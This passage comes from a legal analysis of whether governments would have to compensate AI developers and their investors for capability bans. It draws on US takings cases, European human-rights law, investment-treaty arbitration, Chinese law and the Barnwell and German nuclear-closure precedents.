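The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been much less protective. Oregon requires drug makers to explain large price increases and allows officials to publish trade secrets from these reports if the public interest requires it. Judge Lucy Koh (2025) rejected the drug makers' takings claim in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. She doubted that the total-loss rule applies to trade secrets and compared Oregon's law to the pesticide statute after 1978, since companies knew when they filed their reports that Oregon might publish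 their secrets. She distinguished *Horne* because the raisin growers had to hand over physical goods. The drug makers also weakened their case by arguing that every possible publication would be a taking, when Oregon had not yet published any secrets. If Oregon did publish a company's valuable secret, the company could still sue over that disclosure.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug makers' appeal. The Court makes such requests in about a dozen cases a term and hears roughly 70–75% of those cases, according to Morgan (2026), *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, a commentary from a legal foundation that supports the drug makers.

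Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also wants the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) contends that forced publication of a trade secret should always require payment, because the value of a secret, like that of land, lies in the owner's right to keep others out. This is a serious argument, and one of the First Circuit judges accepted it. The brief is less convincing when it cites *Monsanto* to show that regulated companies can expect secrecy. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had a reasonable expectation of secrecy only for the six years when a statute promised it, and the Court treated heavy regulation as a reason to deny the claim for the earlier period.

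xAI has a case of its own about California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level" summary of their training data. The company sued in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks that this could help a takings claim. It is hard to say that a company accepted conditions that did not yet exist. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without suing, which makes it difficult for xAI to show that the law forces anyone to reveal something valuable.

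In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too "generalized" and "abstract" to be likely to succeed, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports. xAI appealed and put its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

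A law that enforces a capability ban could avoid much of this trouble by requiring companies to disclose their training methods only to a regulator that keeps them confidential. A secret shared this way retains most of its value. Inspectors need to know how a company trains its models, but the public usually does not, and publishing a method for building forbidden systems would defeat the purpose of the ban. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, similarly lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

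Musser advises legislators who want the option to publish some information not to promise secrecy, and to make disclosure a condition of a benefit, such as a licence to operate a model. Some scholars object that the government may not make a company give up property to get a licence. *Horne* gives them some support, because the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could trade for part of the crop. But the Court distinguished raisins from hazardous products like pesticides. A licence to run a model that could help someone make a weapon would resemble permission to sell a pesticide. The comparison would be much weaker for a customer-service chatbot.

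### Placing inspectors on site

Inspections limit a developer's right to keep people off its land. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organisers enter farms to meet workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the rule was a physical taking, although the organisers came only part of the time and the farms lost little money.

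Taken literally, this would make almost every government inspection a taking, so the Court made exceptions. The important one for AI covers health and safety inspections. The government may make access a condition of a permit, licence or registration if the inspections are connected to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. The Court's examples included inspections of pesticides, medicines and nuclear material.

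Federal law does not currently require a licence to train an AI model, so inspections of a lab would fit the exception imperfectly. A bill that created a licence and made inspections a condition of it would be much safer legally. The charter in the Sanders-Casar bill could serve as that licence. Permanent inspectors are harder to justify than occasional visits, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Limiting inspectors to the rooms, records and hours they need to verify compliance could make the statute easier to defend.

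Even if a developer won, it might receive very little for the access itself. In 1982, the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken a landlord's property by letting a cable company install equipment on her building, but the state's usual payment for such installations was $1. The greater risk to a developer is that an inspector might sell its training methods to a competitor. The statute should therefore punish leaks and specify who pays for the harm they cause, as Congress did when it accepted liability for harm done by chemical weapons inspectors.

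### Forced sales and compulsory share transfers

A government could also leave a model intact and change who owns it. In April 2024 Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance a choice between selling TikTok's American business and losing access to the US market. TikTok argued that this was a taking. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim that December because ByteDance could still sell the business. The judges blamed China's export rules for much of the difficulty in selling it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the free speech challenge. A year later ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a group of investors and kept a stake of just under 20%, so courts are unlikely to consider the takings claim further.

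The TikTok ruling would be of limited use to a government defending a capability ban. Congress objected to TikTok's owner, so a sale to someone else solved the problem. A model that is too dangerous for anyone to run has no lawful buyer. The ruling's reasoning fits chips better, because a developer could sell them to a company that would use them for permitted work.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of major AI companies, partly to gain control over them. Government directors could then vote to stop a training run even if no law banned it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that the transfer would plainly be a taking because shares are private property, and that the government would owe payment for half a company just as it would for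 half a house. Sanders calls the transfer a one-time tax, but Somin replies that if that label were enough, the government could take anyone's home and call it a tax payable in land.

Somin also strongly opposes the plan on political grounds, but his legal argument is sound if the plan forces companies to hand over the shares. He concedes that the line between a tax and a taking can be unclear. A tax in dollars that companies could choose to pay in shares would be harder to attack under the Takings Clause, although it might break the Constitution's separate rules on taxing property. The government can also bargain for shares, as the Trump administration did with Intel. Somin thinks this raises other legal problems but is less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation.

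### Arbitration over value

A court order suspending a safety law is usually worse for people who want the law to work than a requirement to compensate developers, because a developer could finish a forbidden training run while the order was in force. Musser therefore recommends that AI statutes include their own procedure for claiming compensation.

The proposal works because the Takings Clause requires payment for a taking but does not forbid it. In *Philip Morris*, Massachusetts had provided no way for the tobacco companies to obtain compensation, and the First Circuit invalidated the whole statute. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* required companies to take disputes about the value of data to arbitration, supervised by the EPA, before going to court, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Musser expects a similar clause to make a court unlikely to strike down an AI law and less likely to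 replace the arbitrator's valuation with its own.

State laws would gain the most from this protection, because a developer would already struggle to get a federal ban suspended on takings grounds. Owners have been able to sue the United States for compensation since 1887, and the Supreme Court relied on that right when it refused to block the pesticide law. The same reasoning would apply to a federal AI ban unless Congress took the right away. Even with an arbitration clause, a developer could still ask for a suspension on other grounds, such as free speech.

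Arbitration could still help at the federal level, because specialists could value a model quickly and in private. Speed matters because a model the government commandeers would, by jhallard's estimate, fall behind the frontier within three months. The statute should fix the date of valuation, or the government could save money by delaying.

If the clause promised payment to anyone whose property lost value, developers could collect for losses that the Constitution does not require the government to cover. The clause could instead let a court decide whether a taking had occurred and leave only the amount to the arbitrator. The Treasury would have to fund the awards. In the pesticide scheme, the competitor that relied on a company's data paid for the data, but nobody else earns money from a model that the government has deleted.

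## Foreign investors and property rights outside the United States

American takings law does not apply to a capability ban imposed by Britain or France, and many shareholders in American developers live abroad. Two other kinds of law could require a government to pay compensation. European human-rights law protects the property of companies as well as people. Investment treaties let a foreign investor take a state to arbitration, usually before a panel of three, without needing its own government to bring the case.

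### Taking property and controlling its use in Europe

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights applies in Britain and every EU country. It protects the "possessions" of any person or company, so an American firm with a data centre in Ireland could rely on it after going through the Irish courts.

Compensation depends largely on whether the state has deprived the owner of property or only controlled its use. A state that deprives an owner must normally pay a sum reasonably related to the property's value, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), though the sum can be below market value if the measure is part of a wider economic reform. If the state only controls use, the Court asks whether it struck a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights. Lack of payment counts against the state but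 does not decide the case. The Court also considers whether the owner could have foreseen the restriction, whether the law singled out a few people and whether the measure was temporary.

The Court has treated even the destruction of property as control of use rather than deprivation. It did so when Belgium slaughtered a company's cattle to stop brucellosis, an infectious disease, and it accepted that Belgium owed nothing. An order to delete model weights could fall into the same category. But the cattle company had broken animal-health rules, so the case is a weaker precedent against a developer that had obeyed the law. By contrast, when the Greek navy built a base on private land, the Court found a deprivation even though the owners kept their title. A government that took over a developer's servers for its own use would probably have to pay too.

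Britain's 1997 handgun ban is a closer parallel to a ban on a finished AI product. In *Findlater v. the United Kingdom*, a Glasgow dealer had paid £2,600 for the goodwill of his business, meaning the value of its name and customers. The government compensated him for his stock of handguns but not for the goodwill. In *Denimark Limited and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the owner of a shooting club put his losses at £15,000 in goodwill, £32,000 in equipment he could no longer use and £31,000 a year in profit. The European Court of Human Rights rejected these claims and a similar one from a wholesaler. It reasoned that a business's value is largely its future income, which is not a possession until the owner has earned it or has an enforceable right to it.

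Under that approach, a European government might compensate a developer for finished weights but not for the models it hoped to build next. Signed contracts are more likely to qualify for compensation. Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, reports that an English judge treated solar companies' signed customer contracts as possessions but not their unsigned ones, even though most of those would have gone ahead.

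Governments sometimes lose even when they only control how property is used. Hungary restricted tobacco sales to holders of a new state licence, and a family grocer who earned about a third of his turnover from tobacco failed to get one. In Vékony v. Hungary (2015) the Court found a violation, partly because he had received no compensation and little time to adapt. Sweden won an earlier case about a mining licence because its law already allowed officials to withdraw such licences after ten years, and the owner knew this when he invested. Passing a general ban early would therefore help a European state, as it would help Congress.

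Shareholders can rarely bring these claims themselves. The Court expects the company to sue, unless it is a small firm barely distinct from its owners or is unable to sue.

An EU-wide ban would also have to comply with Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It requires "fair compensation being paid in good time" when people are deprived of property, but lets the law regulate the use of property as far as the general interest requires (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Article 17*). The EU's highest court, the CJEU, applied it against Hungary in 2019, after Hungary had cancelled, without compensation, foreigners' rights to use farmland. National constitutions can add duties, as Germany's did when the country closed its nuclear plants.

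### Indirect expropriation and the police power

Most investment treaties require compensation for indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps title but loses most of the investment's value. Arbitrators first ask whether the loss was substantial and lasting. Even if it was, many find no expropriation when the state used its police power in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to the danger. Some have considered only the loss. In 2000 a tribunal valuing land that Costa Rica had taken for a nature reserve wrote that the environmental purpose did not affect the duty to pay.

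Investors lost three later health and safety cases. In Methanex v. United States (2005), California had banned MTBE, a petrol additive that was leaking into drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made an ingredient of MTBE, claimed $970 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The tribunal dismissed the claim and ordered Methanex to pay about $4 million in costs. It held that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose and with due process is not an expropriation, unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. Methanex had also entered an industry where regulators constantly reviewed chemicals and often banned them.

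This helps a government that bans AI training, but the tribunal also held that California's ban was too remote from Methanex, which only supplied an ingredient. Methanex was more like a chip supplier than an AI developer.

In Chemtura v. Canada (2010), the investor was an American firm that made and sold the banned products, seed treatments containing the insecticide lindane. Canada's pesticide agency cancelled their registrations after finding that the treatments endangered workers who handled them, and Chemtura claimed about $80 million. The tribunal found no substantial loss, because lindane made up a small part of the Canadian subsidiary's sales, and held that the cancellation was in any case a valid use of the police power. A Canadian review board had criticised parts of the agency's work, but the tribunal declined to re-judge the science and found that the agency had acted in good faith.

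Philip Morris v. Uruguay (2016) concerned Uruguayan rules that allowed only one version of each cigarette brand and required health warnings to cover 80% of the packet. Philip Morris stopped selling several varieties and claimed about $22 million. The tribunal assessed the Uruguayan business as a whole, which was still profitable, and found no expropriation. It also held that a trademark lets its owner stop others from using a name but doesn't give the owner a right to use it free of regulation. A state could make much the same argument about a developer's trade secrets.

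All three investors kept most of their business, so none of the cases tested a ban that destroys a company's only product. A startup with one forbidden model could show a substantial loss, leaving the state to depend entirely on the police-power defence. The state would also have weaker evidence than Uruguay, which could cite decades of research and a World Health Organization treaty. Even so, Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, expect tribunals to let states restrict AI that threatens security or life, including when its risks are untested. Two of the three work for Cooley, a law firm with many technology clients, which makes the concession more persuasive.

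### Fair treatment and official promises

An investor who cannot prove expropriation may still win under the promise of "fair and equitable treatment", which appears in almost 95% of investment treaties. The meaning of this promise varies, but it generally forbids states from making arbitrary or discriminatory decisions, using unfair procedures or breaking expectations that they themselves created.

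In Eco Oro v. Colombia, the two standards produced different results. Colombia banned mining in high-altitude wetlands where Eco Oro, a Canadian company, held a gold concession. In 2021 a majority of the tribunal found no expropriation, because Colombia was using its police power to protect the environment. But a majority found that Colombia had treated Eco Oro unfairly, because the government had been inconsistent for years about where it allowed mining. Eco Oro won no money in the end because it failed to prove the amount of its loss.

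Specific government promises help a foreign investor's claim the most. In Metalclad v. Mexico (2000), federal officials had assured an American company that it had every permit it needed for a hazardous-waste landfill. The town then refused a building permit, and Mexico had to pay $16.7 million.

Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, suggests that AI investors could claim under this standard if they invested in a country with no AI rules and it later adopted strict ones. That seems too generous to investors, because the *Methanex* tribunal required a specific commitment, and a government doesn't make one merely by having no rules. A minister's letter guaranteeing that a data centre could train models of any size for 20 years would be such a commitment. Governments now compete for data centres, which made up more than 20% of the world's new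 cross-border investment projects in 2025, according to UN figures that Eftekhar cites. Officials who want to be able to impose a ban later should promise investors land and electricity but not exemption from future safety laws.

### Which investors could sue

A claimant needs a treaty between its own country and the state it is suing, and an investment in that state's territory. A data centre or a block of shares would normally qualify as an investment. Selling access to a model over the internet, with no local office or servers, might count only as trade. In a case against the United States, a tribunal held that a Canadian company that made drugs in Canada for export had no American investment. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, no tribunal has yet settled whether software or data counts as a protected investment.

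| Investor | State imposing the ban | Can it go to arbitration under a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean or South Korean shareholder in an American developer | United States | Yes, under trade agreements with security exceptions |
| Japanese, British, German, Emirati or Saudi shareholder in an American developer | United States | No |
| Canadian shareholder in an American developer | United States | No, since NAFTA's replacement removed the right |
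| Mexican shareholder in an American developer | United States | Mainly for outright seizure or discrimination |
| American owner of a data centre | Poland or Romania | Yes |
| American owner of a data centre | Britain, France, Germany or Japan | No, but European human-rights law applies in the first three |
| Emirati fund with a stake in a data centre | Britain or France | Yes |
| American investor in China, or Chinese investor in the United States | Either | No |

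Only some foreign investors could take the United States to arbitration over a ban. SoftBank, the Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, could not, but GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic, could try. Singapore's agreement with the United States lets each side take measures that it "considers necessary" for its essential security, and South Korea's requires arbitrators to accept that defence whenever a government invokes it. If the United States justified a ban on national security grounds, a claim under either agreement would probably fail.

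Other treaties leave more for arbitrators to decide. India cancelled a satellite deal on security grounds, and two groups of foreign investors sued. One tribunal rejected India's security defence. The other found that security explained 60% of the decision and reduced the damages, according to *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a note for investors by the law firm White & Case. If a government gave safety as its reason for a ban but also wanted to help domestic companies, a tribunal could likewise attribute only part of the ban to safety.

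A company might try to fill a gap in its treaty protection by moving its shares to a subsidiary in a country with a better treaty, but it would have to do so before the safety law is announced. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after Australia had announced that it would require plain cigarette packets. In 2015 a tribunal refused to hear its claim, ruling that the move was an abuse of the treaty system.

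There are few technology cases to learn from, and most do not concern new regulation. In a pending case, Huawei is seeking more than $625 million from Sweden for excluding it from 5G networks. Opponents of AI companies could also bring claims. Lentner (2025) discusses whether copyright holders could sue states that are too permissive about AI training.

Awards can be large because arbitrators sometimes compensate lost profits that the European Court would exclude. In 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay a mining company about $6 billion, including $4 billion for lost profits from a mine that had never operated, according to the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (2026). A foreign fund that owned 5% of the hypothetical company described earlier would claim $100 million based on the company's $2 billion in sunk costs, or $400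 million based on its $8 billion in lost earnings.

### Compensation under Chinese law

Article 13 of China's constitution requires the state to compensate owners when it expropriates or requisitions private property. The Foreign Investment Law entitles foreign investors to "fair and reasonable" compensation for expropriation. Neither provision covers a rule that forbids a business but lets the owner keep its property. Chinese courts also do not strike down national laws for breaching the constitution.

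A developer's best argument might come from China's Administrative Licensing Law. Under Article 8, officials who withdraw a valid licence because the law has changed must compensate the holder for the resulting property loss. Companies have to register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration, but it is unclear whether registration counts as a licence.

In practice, developers have little reason to expect compensation. In July 2021 China banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects. The founder of New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring firms, said that its revenue fell by 80% and that it dismissed 60,000 staff. The government announced no compensation for the industry's shareholders, many of whom had bought their shares in New York.

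### Excluding claims in an AI treaty

States that agreed to ban certain AI capabilities could also agree that no investor may bring a treaty claim over the ban. The Pacific trade agreement now called the CPTPP is a precedent. After Philip Morris sued Uruguay and Australia, the negotiating countries included a clause that lets any member block investor claims against tobacco controls.

Canada and Colombia had agreed that nothing in their treaty should prevent measures to protect the environment, yet the *Eco Oro* tribunal held that this clause let Colombia take such measures but did not excuse it from paying compensation. An AI treaty should therefore state that the ban creates no right to compensation under any investment agreement between its members. It could make an exception for outright seizure or discrimination, so that a government could not use safety as a pretext to take over a foreign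 competitor's data centre.

Withdrawing from existing investment treaties would be slower. Many of them continue to protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends, though the member countries can agree to cancel that protection, as most EU countries did in 2020 for treaties among themselves.

An exclusion would bind only the states that joined. If Britain signed and the United Arab Emirates did not, an Emirati fund could still sue Britain under the two countries' older treaty. Governments would also need to check their own statutes and contracts, because some national investment laws give foreign investors a separate right to arbitration. According to UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, investors have won 58% of the claims under such laws that were decided on the merits. Nine in ten of all claims under these laws have been against developing economies.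 A developing country that hosts a large data centre could therefore owe compensation for enforcing a ban even if every investment treaty it had signed excluded the claim.

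## Nuclear closures: reprocessing in America and power plants in Germany

In 1977 the United States stopped private companies from extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, because other governments or terrorists could use the plutonium to make bombs. A partly built plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened, and the courts refused its owners compensation. Germany shut its nuclear power stations early after the 2011 Fukushima accident and paid their owners about €2.4 billion. Barnwell is the closest precedent for a capability ban, because the government blocked a new technology on security grounds before the owners had used it.

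### How Barnwell came to stand idle

Spent reactor fuel still contains uranium and a little plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates from the radioactive waste for use in new fuel. American companies could not own nuclear technology until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let them build a plant with one permit and run it with another, an operating licence. The regulator had to refuse the operating licence if issuing it would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety.

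Federal officials spent the next 20 years urging companies to enter reprocessing. According to Yannello, the trial judge in the later lawsuit *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, the Atomic Energy Commission announced in 1956 that it would invite proposals for private plants, and offered access to its laboratories and a first supply of spent fuel. The commission also suggested business partners, hired a predecessor of the Barnwell venture to manage a federal plant in Idaho so that the company could learn the work, and helped to provide land for the Barnwell plant from a neighbouring weapons site.

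Allied Chemical, Gulf Oil and Royal Dutch/Shell formed Allied-General Nuclear Services, which began building in 1971. That year a court ruling forced the commission to review the environmental effects of nuclear projects, and Allied-General asked to keep building during the review. The commission agreed, but told the company to proceed "at their own risk", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988).

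By the end of 1976 three of the five main facilities were essentially complete, with enough capacity for the spent fuel of about 50 reactors. Construction had cost about $214 million, or $487 million in 1982 dollars, according to GAO's *Status And Commercial Potential Of The Barnwell Nuclear Fuel Plant* (1984), a report by Congress's auditors. The owners estimated that finishing the plant would cost another $705 million, mainly for facilities to turn liquid plutonium and liquid waste into solids.

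By then the federal government had turned against commercial reprocessing. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reprocessing plant, and French and West German companies were negotiating to sell the technology to Pakistan and Brazil. President Gerald Ford called for a delay in 1976. On 7 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, hoping that other countries would follow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, ended its proceedings that December without deciding whether Barnwell could run safely.

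The owners challenged the moratorium and lost in 1979, although the appeals court warned the regulator that it could not put off a decision forever. They also tried to sell the plant to the government. Facing South's *Barnwell* gives the price as $497 million. Stucker's *Nuclear White Elephant* (1982) reports that President Ronald Reagan and his budget director rejected a purchase in March 1981. Reagan lifted the ban that October, but the owners never asked the regulator to resume work on their licence. They sued for $500 million in March 1983 and closed the plant at the end of the year.

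Federal research contracts were the nearest thing to a settlement. Yannello put the government's spending at Barnwell between 1977 and 1983 at some $100 million, and GAO counted $89 million. Staats (1978), the head of GAO, advised Congress in *An Evaluation of Federal Support of the Barnwell Reprocessing Plant* to keep paying for short-term studies there, to keep the plant and its staff available during an international study to find safer methods. But Congress barred use of the money to prepare the plant for reprocessing, and the owners made no profit from the contracts.

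### Why the American courts refused to pay

Yannello dismissed the claim as premature because the regulator had never refused a licence. He added that the owners would have lost anyway, since they had invested under a law that already made their licence depend on national security. He compared them to makers of artificial sweeteners, who can suddenly lose a product if new research links it to cancer. In his view, investors who would have kept the profits had to bear the loss.

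The Federal Circuit also ruled against the owners in February 1988. It gave two independent reasons, which the U.S. Department of Justice quotes and summarises in its brief. First, it held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, a principle it called "dispositive". Second, it held that the owners had accepted the risk of a refusal, even on grounds that nobody had foreseen when they started. The judges reasoned that nuclear fission was so new and so frightening that the government could not have meant to give up its power to change its mind.

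The owners also argued that the government had talked them into building the plant. For the purposes of the case, the government's lawyers agreed that its encouragement amounted to "inducement". The court dismissed that encouragement as "jawboning", because officials had never guaranteed a licence or signed a contract to provide one. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

NL Industries, a supplier, also lost its takings claim. It had built a costly fleet of equipment to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and the ban made the fleet useless. *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States* (Nichols, 1988) held that losing a customer is not a taking, relying on the Supreme Court's 1923 decision about the requisitioned steel. But the judges left the trial court to decide the company's other claim, that the government's conduct had created an unwritten contract.

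### How far Barnwell resembles an AI ban

Carter's reasons closely resembled those for a capability ban. He feared what other people might do with the plant's product, and he wanted other countries to follow America's example. The government accepted, again for the purposes of the case, that it had given up domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in talks about weapons. The owners complained that the government had sacrificed them for diplomacy when no regulator had found their plant unsafe, but they lost. AI developers would therefore gain little by showing that the US government had banned their work mainly to draw China into an agreement.

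The policy had limited success abroad, and the government went on reprocessing fuel for its own weapons, but neither fact helped the owners. France, Britain, Japan, Russia and China have all developed reprocessing since, according to *Trip Report* (Lee and Little, 2025), an account of a visit to the site by two members of a South Carolina advisory council. An AI developer could likewise lose its business because of a ban that its foreign competitors ignored.

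The Barnwell case also seems to weaken federal encouragement of AI, such as the White House's AI Action Plan, as a basis for compensation. Allied-General had received land, training and two decades of personal urging from officials, but the Federal Circuit thought even that did not amount to a promise.

The main difference between Barnwell and AI development is the licence. Barnwell's owners knew from the start that they could not run the plant without one. Federal law has not required a licence to train an AI model, so developers who lawfully trained and sold models did not accept the same condition. The cases would be much more alike if Congress created a charter like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, because a company that then started a training run would be taking a risk similar to the one Barnwell's owners took.

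Without a licence to cite, the government would have to rely on the Federal Circuit's broader statement that nobody has a right to endanger the public. That statement is less secure than it was in 1988, because in 1992 the Supreme Court's *Lucas* decision limited such defences for land that has lost all its value. Barnwell might not meet that test, because the owners kept the land and buildings, and police officers now train in the main building.

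Barnwell had also never operated commercially. In this respect it resembles a training run that the law halts before the model is ready. If the law instead forbids a finished model that already has paying customers, the developer's loss is more definite and a court would find it easier to value.

Developers could cite Barnwell against the government. The *Tahoe-Sierra* ruling rests on the idea that property regains its value when a temporary ban ends, but the Barnwell plant did not. Reagan lifted the ban after four and a half years, but by then uranium was cheap, utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors, and the companies that might have used the plant no longer trusted federal policy. An AI model could lose its value under a shorter ban, because models become outdated much faster than reprocessing plants.

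A court might dismiss a developer's claim as premature. The Barnwell owners waited years for a decision on their licence, and the trial judge then told them that they had sued too early. The Sanders-Casar pause would begin before the new department had any procedure for granting charters. Until it had one, no company could obtain the charter refusal that a court might require.

### What the Barnwell plant was worth

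The owners' claim of $500 million was close to what they had spent on the plant, adjusted for inflation. But GAO reported that reprocessing at Barnwell would cost $300 to $350 per kilogram of spent fuel, while the recovered uranium and plutonium would be worth less than $240. At full capacity of 1,500 metric tons a year, the plant would have lost at least $90 million annually.

In 1979, when uranium cost $43 a pound, the engineering firm Bechtel judged a plant similar to Barnwell economically attractive. By 1983 the price had fallen below $25. A court awarding lost earnings could have calculated a large sum from the forecasts of the late 1970s, or almost nothing from 1983 prices. The same problem would arise with an AI model whose expected revenue depends on a boom that may not last.

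### Germany's bargain and its reversals

West Germany had promoted nuclear power since the 1950s. In 2001 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the energy companies to phase it out. The agreement, which became law in April 2002, capped the total electricity each plant could still produce, counting from January 2000 (Federal Constitutional Court 2020). Officials calculated the caps from an expected operating life of 32 years, according to Fehling and Overkamp's German case note, *BVerfG, Urt. v. 6.12.2016*.

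This arrangement grandfathered the plants by giving each an allowance of electricity it could still generate. It compensated the companies with operating time, at no cost to the treasury, and let them transfer allowances between plants. RWE received an especially valuable allowance, about 107 million megawatt-hours, for its plant at Mülheim-Kärlich, which had run for little more than a year before the courts annulled its permit. RWE could use this allowance at its other plants, and in return it dropped a lawsuit for damages against the state that had issued the faulty permit.

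Angela Merkel's government reversed the policy in 2010 and gave the plants an average of 12 more years. The companies began spending money on upgrades. When the Fukushima accident happened a few months later, the government immediately ordered the oldest reactors to stop for three months. In July 2011 parliament cancelled the extension, permanently closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022.

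The new dates did more than restore the 2002 agreement, which had let a plant run until it used up its allowance, however long that took. With a fixed closing date, a company might still have part of its allowance left when its last plant shut.

E.ON, RWE and Sweden's Vattenfall complained to the Constitutional Court, and press reports put their combined losses at about €19 billion. EnBW, the other large operator, did not join them because public authorities own almost all of it, and German public bodies cannot normally invoke the right to property. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, but the court let it sue as an exception because of Germany's commitment to European law.

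### Which losses the German court held payable

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* upheld most of the 2011 law. The judges found no expropriation, because under German law the state must acquire the property for an expropriation to occur, and it had not. The law limited how owners could use their plants, and such limits require compensation only if the burden would otherwise be unreasonable. The judges also held that parliament could respond to public fear after Fukushima even though the accident had revealed nothing new about German reactors. A government that banned AI systems after a disaster abroad could make the same argument.

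The court found an unreasonable burden in two places:

- **Output that companies could no longer use.** RWE and Vattenfall did not have enough plants left to use up substantial parts of their 2002 allowances before the closing dates. They could sell the rest only to competitors, who had little reason to offer a fair price. The allowances were not property in their own right, but the court gave them special protection because the companies had received them as part of the agreed exit.
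- **Money spent because of the 2010 extension.** Parliament voted for the extension on 28 October 2010, and the government turned against it on 16 March 2011. The law had to provide compensation for investments that companies had made between those dates in reliance on the extension and that its cancellation had made worthless.

Parliament did not have to compensate the companies for the extra years themselves or the profits they would have brought, because it had granted those years in 2010 as a political choice and the companies had done nothing to earn them. For the unused output, the court let parliament choose between allowing some plants to run longer, making sure that the companies could sell their allowances on fair terms, and paying the companies. A payment did not have to match the full market value.

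In 2018 parliament passed an amendment that was to take effect only once the European Commission had approved it or formally confirmed that it needed no approval. The Commission had sent only an informal letter, and Vattenfall complained again. In September 2020 the court held that the amendment had never come into force and that parliament still had to fix the law (Federal Constitutional Court, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). The judges also objected that the amendment required companies to try to sell their allowances on "reasonable" terms without telling them in advance which terms would count.

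The government and the four companies announced a settlement in March 2021, and parliament put it into law that summer.

| Company | For unused 2002 output (€ million) | For investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

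The price for unused output was €33.22 per megawatt-hour, so RWE's €860 million covered about 26 million megawatt-hours, or roughly a quarter of the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance. E.ON received the least, although its claim of about €8 billion was the largest. EnBW received €80 million even though it had never gone to court.

The government had already refunded the companies a larger sum, about €6.3 billion, after the Constitutional Court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel in 2017. That refund was unrelated to the closures, so it should not count as compensation for them.

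### Vattenfall's arbitration

Vattenfall had a second route because it was a foreign investor. In 2012 it took Germany to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects cross-border investments in energy, and claimed about €4.7 billion plus interest. Germany argued that EU law did not allow a company from one member state to bring such a case against another member state. The tribunal rejected that objection in 2018.

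The arbitration tribunal in Vattenfall's case never decided whether Germany's nuclear closures had broken the Energy Charter Treaty. The companies agreed in their 2021 settlement with Germany to drop all their cases, and the tribunal ended the arbitration that November without an award. Vattenfall received about 30% of what it had claimed in the arbitration.

The arbitration probably encouraged Germany to settle, but it does not seem to have raised Vattenfall's compensation rate. RWE, a German company with no treaty claim, received the same amount per megawatt-hour. The Constitutional Court had already ordered a remedy for both companies.

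### What official promises were worth

Specific official promises explain these results better than the size of the losses does. Barnwell's owners lost almost everything they had invested and received no compensation, because nobody had promised them a licence. RWE and Vattenfall were compensated for allowances that the government had negotiated with them and written into law. E.ON's large claim rested mostly on extra years that it had done little to earn.

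Without reprocessing, American utilities had nowhere to send their spent fuel, and the Department of Energy signed contracts to begin collecting it by January 1998. It missed the date, and the courts held that it had broken its contracts with every nuclear utility, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Lee and Little put the cost to the government at more than $750 million a year, and the total liability at as much as $44.5 billion. Barnwell's owners, who had built a plant to take the same kind of fuel, had no such contract and received no compensation.

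The German extension of 2010 does not fit this explanation well. It was a statutory promise, as clear as a government can make, yet the court let parliament cancel it and compensate the companies only for a few months of wasted investment. Compensation seems to have depended on whether a company had given something up or spent money because of the promise. The companies had accepted the end of their industry in return for the 2002 allowances, and RWE had also dropped a lawsuit.

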